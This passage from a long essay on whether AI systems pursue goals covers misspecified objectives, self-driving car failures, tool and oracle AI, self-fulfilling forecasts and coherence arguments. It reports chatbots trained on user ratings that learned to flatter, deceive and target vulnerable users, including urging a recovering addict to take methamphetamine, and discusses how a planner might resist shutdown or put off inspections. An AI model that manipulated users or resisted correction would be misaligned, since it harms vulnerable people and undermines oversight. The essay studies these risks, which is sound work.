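The loss here is small because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the set of achievable states at least that good must be closed and bounded, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising *any* fixed objective that leaves something out will eventually push utility below any level you name.

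This striking result depends heavily on two assumptions. The robot must be able to trade away everything people value for the thing it is optimising, and it must continue until no further gain is possible. A car's planner chooses among a few paths and stops when the trip ends. It can still do terrible harm to a person it has failed to take into account, but it can't keep sacrificing everything else in the city to shorten journeys. A separate question is how large an error in its goal a more powerful system could safely have.

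An objective can also cause harm by giving something the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a stepping stone towards its goal, at one twentieth of the reward for the goal itself. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to a state where it earns nothing for a very long time, so the best policy is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The case depends on the long wait, but it shows that a small error in an objective can produce a large error in behaviour.

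Maier and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how far developers can optimise a flawed objective before it causes harm, so developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. The first claim is fair, but their argument from there to loss of control relies on instrumental convergence as well as misspecification.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the loss in their model. The robot can hold everything outside its objective constant, although this is hard when nobody has a full list of what that includes. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and doesn't obstruct them. Companies that run driverless cars already do something like this when they update the software after an accident.

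### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which left plenty of time to stop. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she was stationary or travelling along the next lane.

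With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted that the "bicycle" would be in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around it. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at the system's maximum as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have slowed to below 20 mph by the time it reached her.

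The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other things. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

A heavier weight on collisions wouldn't have fixed the main error. If the software predicts almost no chance of a collision, the weighted risk is still close to zero. The braking rules were closer to a misspecified objective. They were written to avoid false alarms and didn't count hitting someone more slowly as an improvement, much like a reward function that records only whether a collision happened. Uber later changed both the tracking and the braking.

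### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, and one of its recalls is a fairly clear case of a system giving one goal too much weight. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. People want a car to avoid hazards, but here that goal apparently counted for too much against staying out of a closed lane. The remedy included changing the priorities.

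Three Waymo cars still entered another construction closure, and after this and other incidents California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere and later that month recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

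Another recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it had designed the cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that one reasonable aim worked against a more important one. The software fix for this recall may have failed too. The regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

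On a 40 mph road, one of Waymo's cars detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo first responded by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Taking options away from the car is crude, but it works even if nobody yet knows how to score a flooded road correctly.

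Despite these failures, the cars crash much less often than people do. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. This is 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often,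 according to *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures.

Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, where its construction-zone problem arose. The US also has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we can't learn much about deaths alone even from 271 million miles. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that a flawed objective makes a machine more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces, who also have flawed objectives and sometimes drive drunk.

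### Why no car resists being parked

Self-driving cars don't drive away from technicians to avoid being switched off, and they don't hoard charge for future trips. The chess robot argument implies that they should, because a car that is switched off can't reach its destination. Waymo's cars sometimes wait for customers in parking spaces with the driving software running, and they stay parked.

The planner's narrow options explain part of this. It can only output paths, so it can't copy itself to another computer or bribe the technician. But driving away is a path, and the planner only scores paths, so something else must keep the car in its space.

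The car doesn't hoard resources because it plans only seconds ahead, and a full battery doesn't change any penalty in the next ten seconds. But this short horizon doesn't explain why the car obeys people who try to stop it. Stopping causes an immediate delay, so the formula for the parked van would give slipping past them a lower penalty if that saved time and carried little risk of a collision. Paoletto describes a video of a Waymo doing something similar, trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and one of the November recalls covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. The software most likely misread the officers or gave their signals too little weight, and neither error requires the car to have a reason to protect itself.

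The best explanation for why the parked car doesn't resist shutdown is that its planner, like a chess program, has no model of its own shutdown and so can't plan to prevent it. The planner predicts what other road users will do, but it is designed on the assumption that the car will follow whatever path it picks. A parked car also has no trip that shutdown could delay. And shutdown doesn't go through the planner. The operator of Uber's test car, for example, could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

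Training could weaken this protection even if the planner never represents shutdown. If developers reward a network for every mile it drives and end the run whenever a human takes over, training will favour anything that makes takeovers rarer. Usually that will be better driving, but it could also be driving that only looks fine to the person in the seat.

A general-purpose robot would lack the protection that a narrow set of options gives a self-driving car. It has hands, and its usefulness comes from being able to do things nobody listed in advance. It would also plan further ahead, perhaps an hour when cleaning a house, and would need to predict interruptions to plan around them. Once it can predict that someone is about to switch it off halfway through the job, it could score stopping that person as another possible action.

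Software that manages a whole fleet of taxis might have no body, but it would plan days or months ahead. Keeping batteries full before a busy weekend, or reserving chargers that a rival might want, would be ordinary good planning. The software would also have to model its cars being out of service, because they earn nothing while they're in the workshop. That isn't the same as modelling its own shutdown, though a company might add that so the software could plan around server maintenance. Long before it could model its own shutdown, the software could start putting off inspections if its objective counted completed trips and gave too little weight to safety. The company could prevent this by not letting the software change inspection dates, but only if somebody foresaw the problem.

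## Can a system that only answers questions be dangerous?

A self-driving car's planner can output only paths. A stricter precaution would be to build systems that output only answers and leave all action to people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) call such a system an oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They think it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because its answers affect the world through the people who read them. If an oracle has a goal that it could pursue better with more freedom, and it understands people well enough, it could try to persuade them to give it that freedom.

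### The map and the taxi

Holden Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that an oracle like this is an agent locked in a box, and that nobody has to build the agent. He proposed tool AI instead, which computes an answer or plan, displays it and stops. At the time, Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

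An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out the action. The tool instead shows the user the action, its probable effects, and other actions that would score well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can build a tool without building an agent.

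Karnofsky slightly overstated the case when he wrote that Google Maps has no single quantity it is trying to maximise, since it does pick the highest-scoring route. But it scores only the routes, not the effect of displaying one, so misleading a user would not raise any route's score. Karnofsky also complained, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that Omohundro's definition of AI assumes what is in dispute by treating every intelligent system as one that pursues goals.

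One commenter compared using a map to find the airport with getting into a taxi and saying "take me to the airport". The taxi is less work, which is why people will want agents even if tools are safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses this commercial pressure. Another commenter imagined telling a superintelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and the car emailing other drivers to manipulate them into staying at home. A map may also compare routes by travel time, but it has no model of how people will react, so it couldn't plan to manipulate them even if it had the means.

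Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "show people a plan" sounds simple only because it is in English. A general planning tool would need four parts that nobody knew how to build. It would have to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, search far more plans than it could check one by one, and explain the result. Explaining the result is harder than it looks. If the tool displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may have no way to check the prediction and would have to take it on faith.

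The designers might respond by scoring plans higher if users can understand them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This example doesn't work against the tool Karnofsky described. The false report scores well only if the system can choose what to tell the patient and counts the patient's reaction as part of the plan. A tool that scores treatments and prints the winner in a fixed format does neither. But a fixed format works much better for maps than for medicine. To explain a new drug usefully, a system has to select from a huge number of possible explanations, and any measure it uses to select one will probably refer to what the reader ends up believing. So Karnofsky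 seems right about maps, but Yudkowsky's point that calculating an answer and displaying it get harder to separate as answers get harder to explain also seems right.

A system that only answers questions can also cause harm without deceiving anyone. If people carry out a plan they don't understand, and the measure used to choose it leaves out something they care about, the plan does the same damage as if a machine had carried it out.

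### What training does to an answer

Neither side of this debate was thinking of language models. A contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought both sides were fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining extremely non-agentic. Language models began as pure predictors of text, and companies have since turned them into agents.

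In the first stage of training, a language model reads existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The objective is to minimise this loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the actual token at position t. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

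Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "coffee" 70% of the time and "tea" 30% of the time. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.76. A model gets the lowest average loss by predicting the true frequencies. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this loss is one of the standard strictly proper scoring rules with its sign reversed.

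At this stage training can't select an answer for its effect on a reader, because the model is scored on how well it predicts text that already exists and that its predictions can't change. The model may still learn a lot about manipulation, since the internet contains plenty of advertising and fraud, and it will write persuasively if persuasive text would probably come next.

The next stage changes this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, observes that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To close the gap, OpenAI's researchers asked people to compare pairs of answers. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

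probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model to produce answers with a high value of

r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the adjusted model and the earlier model give to the answer. The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and β sets how strongly.

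Training on a reward r that predicts human approval selects answers for their effect on a reader. An accurate, clear answer is often the best way to win approval. But if the person comparing the answers can't tell which one is right, or enjoys being agreed with, training will favour the more pleasing answer.

The trained model may only have learned habits that people liked, without planning to please anyone, much as the maze agents may only have had a habit of walking towards keys. Either of two further changes would bring it closer to the chess robot. A company could reward the model for what users do later, such as coming back the next day. This longer horizon would favour replies that prepare the user for something several messages ahead. Or the running system could draft several replies, predict how the user would react to each, and send the one with the best predicted reaction, so that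 the system itself would be choosing answers for their effect on the user.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Even a system that optimises only for accuracy can have a reason to influence people. Suppose someone asks it how likely a bank is to fail, and depositors will hear the answer. If the system answers 20%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of failure really is 20%. If it answers 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 95%.

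Score the forecast by its squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the forecaster announces p and the true probability is also p, the bank fails with probability p, for an error of (1 − p)², and survives with probability 1 − p, for an error of p². The expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected squared error is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A forecaster that minimises its error and takes its own influence into account therefore forecasts the failure at 95%. It does so because that makes the outcome easier to predict, even if it has no aim of harming the bank.

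Each forecast states a probability that is correct once the public has heard it, so a regulator who checked the forecaster's record would find it excellent.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of the bank example, in which every possible forecast produces some probability of failure. Three forecasts come true exactly as announced, but the forecaster can beat all of them, as a calculation from their formula shows:

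| Announced chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by this measure if it announces certain ruin, which is both harmful and slightly false. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, scoring well normally conflicts with being honest. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. They also prove that no rule can do this in general when there are three or more outcomes. Even under the special rules, the forecaster prefers some honest forecasts to others, so it might still choose the bank run. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that standard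 scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

### Why a model fitted to the past need not do this

The bank argument assumes a forecaster that lowers its error by influencing what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of forecasts that affect what they predict, distinguishes two ways of achieving a low error, learning (fitting the world as it is) and steering (changing the world into one that is easier to fit). A model trained on records of old bank failures can only learn, because its forecasts can't cause a bank run in 1931.

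Such a model could still influence banks once people start reading its forecasts. If its developers keep retraining it on new data, it may settle on a forecast that comes true when announced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem that guarantees this for a certain class of models, as long as the world doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model. In the smoother bank example, suppose the developers publish a forecast for many similar banks, then repeatedly replace it with the failure rate they observe. Forecasts that start between 10% and 60% drift down to 10%, while those that start between 60% and 90% climb to 90%.

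So retraining can still end in a wave of bank runs, but that happens because of where it started, not because the process selects for failure as the easier outcome to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system like this would probably be safer than one that optimises through its influence. This seems right, though the runs would still harm depositors at the 90% banks.

Accuracy isn't a good enough target in either case. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts of events that it influences, however people react. But these forecasts may be useless. If hearing "50%" turns each person's outcome into a coin flip, a forecaster who announces 50% for everybody will look perfectly calibrated.

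A model that only answers questions could still learn to steer events if developers publish its forecasts, wait for the outcomes and reward it for accuracy. Training could then favour forecasts that make events easier to predict, even if the model never reasons about its influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a way around this, the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an event E occurs in which the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

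R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if E occurs and 0 if it doesn't, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so frightening the depositors gains it nothing. Its best policy is to report what would happen if it stayed silent.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and received a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden and stayed above zero when they were public. A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but they deliberately gave up that sort of accuracy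 in their design.

This trade is often a good one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they hope to prevent the disasters they are warned about. An ordinary accuracy score would count a prediction as wrong if the warning helped people prevent the disaster.

The design has awkward requirements, though. Somebody must be willing to ignore the oracle sometimes, perhaps when its answer matters most, and the question must have an outcome that a machine can score without being fooled. People also can't simply ask a second oracle when the first one's answer disappears, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to confirm that the incentive to influence the world vanishes,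 because the actual world no longer affects the reward. This result covers only the incentive, and an imperfectly trained network might still have other tendencies.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers and rewards it for one answer at a time. This is closer to what makes Google Maps safe, but a forecaster that can only answer "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" could still start a bank run.

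A different approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of failure if the central bank lends the bank money and the chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the bank only through the central bank's decision, the correct answers don't depend on what the forecaster announces. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary scoring rules can still reward wrong answers, because only the forecast for the option the central bank chooses can be checked against the outcome. If failure without a loan is almost certain, and the outcome with a loan is hard to call, a forecaster can improve its score by giving forecasts that discourage the loan. The paper proposes two fixes, one of which ties the forecaster's score partly to how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

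### Answers that please and answers that persuade

The bank is a thought experiment, but there is real evidence about systems rewarded for people's reactions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The update had done well in automated tests and small user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

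A model can become sycophantic without planning anything. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier work in which training on human preferences strengthened some kinds of sycophancy, possibly because people tend to choose answers that affirm their own opinions. Researchers often couldn't tell whether the problem came from the reward model, the algorithm that optimises against it, or both together. The paper proposes changing the training so that agreement with the user's stance can't increase, while keeping the model otherwise as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

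In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive these vulnerable users. In one case, a chatbot urged a recovering addict to take some methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved well with almost everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

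Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers deliberately made some of these users gullible. Even so, the experiments are stronger evidence than the OpenAI episode that training on feedback can produce behaviour tailored to a particular reader. The chatbots behaved as if they were trying to win each user's approval, and that description would have predicted much of what they did with new users. By the test of predicting behaviour in new situations, they had something like a goal, though a fairly short-sighted one.

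How much a system could achieve by manipulating people through its answers depends partly on how persuasive it is. A conversation with an AI can shift people's opinions, so we can't count on users to see through an oracle's manipulation. But this ability to persuade is only weak evidence that a chatbot would manipulate people unprompted.

### Scientist AI

If the trouble begins when training rewards a system for people's reactions, one response is never to train it that way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting or trying to please. One part, a world model, would generate theories that might explain the data and estimate how probable each one is. The other, an inference machine, would answer questions by weighing the theories together, so that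 its answers reflect any uncertainty in the evidence.

A Scientist AI would treat what people say as evidence to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it. If an article calls a bank perfectly safe, a language model learns that articles about banks contain such sentences. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely the bank is to be safe and, separately, infer why someone might have written that it was.

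Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The threshold would have to be very low, because an agent that takes a thousand actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, starting with open-source models.

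One old objection is that a system that only answers questions cannot exist. In an essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and it does seem to confuse choosing what to think about with having goals in the outside world. AlphaZero constantly selects which line of play to examine next, but this never gives it a reason to do anything outside chess. The objection is stronger if the system must also run experiments or gather its own data, because these are actions in the world, and some of them would be more informative if people didn't interfere.

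Someone could also easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor still had none, and the system could plan to avoid being shut down if that helped achieve the goal. Using the predictor as a guardrail doesn't require such a loop, but nothing in the predictor prevents someone else from building one.

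Removing the reward for influence also leaves part of the bank forecast problem unsolved. The system no longer prefers the bank run, but each of the two forecasts would still come true if the system gave it, so somebody has to decide how it chooses between them. One option is to have it answer as if nobody would hear, as the counterfactual oracle does.

### Harm without a goal

None of these designs prevents misuse by the person asking the questions. In a 2011 conversation with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky said that the owner of a tool AI would want to develop superweapons as well as medical advances as soon as possible. A system that accurately explains how to make a virus more contagious, or how to break into a hospital's computers, can help a user cause a catastrophe even if it has no goals of its own.

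This danger grows as the answers improve, and it calls for different precautions from those that would restrain the chess robot. Developers can limit access, leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the system to refuse certain requests. Refusing well is hard for a pure tool, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus. To help the researcher and refuse the terrorist, the system has to predict what each would do with the answer, which requires information about its users that a tool such as a map doesn't need.

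## Must an intelligent system behave as if it were maximising something?

Tool AI and Scientist AI both depend on developers being able to build a very capable system without giving it a goal. Some AI safety researchers doubt that such a system would remain without one. They argue that a system that doesn't consistently maximise something will waste things it values, and that a sufficiently intelligent system will stop wasting them and so end up behaving like a maximiser, whatever its designers intended. These are known as coherence arguments. If they are sound, the premise that advanced AI will pursue goals follows largely from mathematics, and designers have little control over whether it does.

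### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader gives it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent has A again but is three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

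Circular preferences can arise naturally. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic thinks an extra $500 doesn't make up for dropping one rank, but an extra $1,000 makes up for dropping two. A corrupt dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 each time the academic moves through all three jobs and back to the first.

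An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape this simple pump. It can see that if it trades C for B, it will then pay to get A back, leaving it with A and less money. It prefers C to that outcome, so it stops trading when it has C.

Gustafsson has another version that works even if the agent has foresight. The trader first offers to let the agent keep A for a dollar. If the agent refuses, the trader offers it B, and if it refuses that too, it may choose between C and A. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would choose C over A at the last step, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B. The agent pays if having A rather than B is worth more than a dollar to it. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing twice and then choosing A, but it knows it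 wouldn't choose A. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers could take more than a million dollars from the agent.

### From money pumps to maximisers

The step from avoiding losses to maximising relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem has four axioms:

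- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other probability above zero.
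- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than getting Y for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome o a number u(o), called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = Σ p(o) × u(o)

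Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o. The utilities come from the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, and a pear to getting nothing. We can set the utility of an apple to 1 and of getting nothing to 0. The axioms guarantee that some chance of an apple is exactly as good to the agent as a certain pear. If that chance is 70%, the pear has a utility of 0.7, and the agent will prefer a pear to a 60% chance of an apple.

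Omohundro and later Yudkowsky used results like this to predict that an advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser. They argued that an agent that violates the axioms can suffer avoidable losses, and that an advanced AI won't accept such losses. The conclusion sounds alarming because Omohundro's chess robot is a maximiser of this kind.

### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, who came up with the tic-tac-toe test, pointed out in 2018 that this conclusion is true of everything. Imagine a robot that only twitches, because its motors follow a long list of random numbers. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

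U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot does after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so the robot maximises U. We can write a function like this for any system, since it only lists what the system does.

But the robot isn't goal-directed. If somebody tries to unplug it, it keeps twitching until the power stops. A robot with the goal of twitching as many times as possible would have the same reasons as the chess robot to guard its plug. So although every system maximises some utility function, not every system is goal-directed, and we can't infer from the theorem that an advanced AI will pursue goals.

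The same trick can explain away a money pump. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to be in Paris for a while. An agent that pays three dollars to get back to A might likewise have wanted exactly that series of trades. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by counting two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. This rule is sensible for judging whether an agent is rational, but we can't use it to predict what a machine will care about.

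The theorem has stronger implications if we assume that the agent cares only about the state of the world at some moment, such as how much fruit and money it has. Most examples rely on this assumption without stating it. But then much of what people attribute to the theorem comes from the assumption.

Shah's objection also weakens the claim that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If we change one entry in U, the robot twitches differently once. Small errors are dangerous only in utility functions that describe a goal.

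Shah does think that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but his reason is that people find such systems useful. Yudkowsky's reply to Shah also depends on what people do. He argues that if developers score a system by later outcomes during training, strategies that run in circles will score poorly, so the trained system will behave more as if it had ranked the outcomes. This seems right, but the argument depends on how developers train AI and would fail for a system trained in some other way.

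### Goals as the shortest description

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but tries to defend the link between maximising and goals. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the *shortest* computer program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. If a robot makes the same twitch again and again, a program can predict it by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that treated the robot as a maximiser would need extra code to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and score them, and its predictions would be no better. A good chess program's moves are usually much easier to predict by asking what would win.

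This excludes the twitching robot for a good reason, since U is no shorter than a list of the robot's twitches. Shah replied that the idea proves too much, because many people predict their laptop best by imagining that it is trying to do something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works only against a looser version of the proposal, in which a system is goal-directed if *you* find it easiest to predict by imagining that it has goals. The shortest program for predicting a laptop probably wouldn't refer to goals.

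A more serious difficulty is that we have to know what a system does before we can look for the shortest program that predicts it. If we already knew what it would do when somebody tried to switch it off, we wouldn't need to ask whether it was goal-directed.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically imply goals, but thinks logical implication is the wrong test. An argument can show that some kinds of behaviour are much more likely without ruling any out. Grace also objects that a system's behaviour can look coherent even when the system is in internal conflict.

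A robot might twitch because it has urges that pull it in different directions. We could still write down a utility function that its twitching maximises, but if the robot can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and then its behaviour will change. Similarly, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple is much more likely to drive off eventually, even though both cars are parked now.

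Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they originally got for $5. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and merely weights these aims differently in each comparison, it is losing money by its own standards, though it may instead like agreeing to things.

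The pressure to fix this inconsistency could come from the assistant, from developers who want a better product, or from competition with less wasteful assistants. Grace expects the fix to make the assistant's existing preferences more consistent. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than start to value one particular sequence of trades. Because it no longer undoes its own work, it will also push harder towards its goals. The pressure towards coherence is therefore probably also a pressure towards goal-directedness.

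Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and the answer matters a great deal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what must be true before an agent will reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of those losses must move it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Humans often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and Grace notes that we have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. A system with nothing like preferences, such as the robot that follows random numbers, may be under no pressure at all.

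In a later exchange, Shah largely agreed with Grace that coherence arguments could show how a system goes from weakly having goals to strongly having them. But these arguments can't show that an intelligent system will have goals in the first place. I think this is the most useful way to divide the problem, because it separates a language model that has learned only to predict old text from an agent that runs a business.

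### Health points

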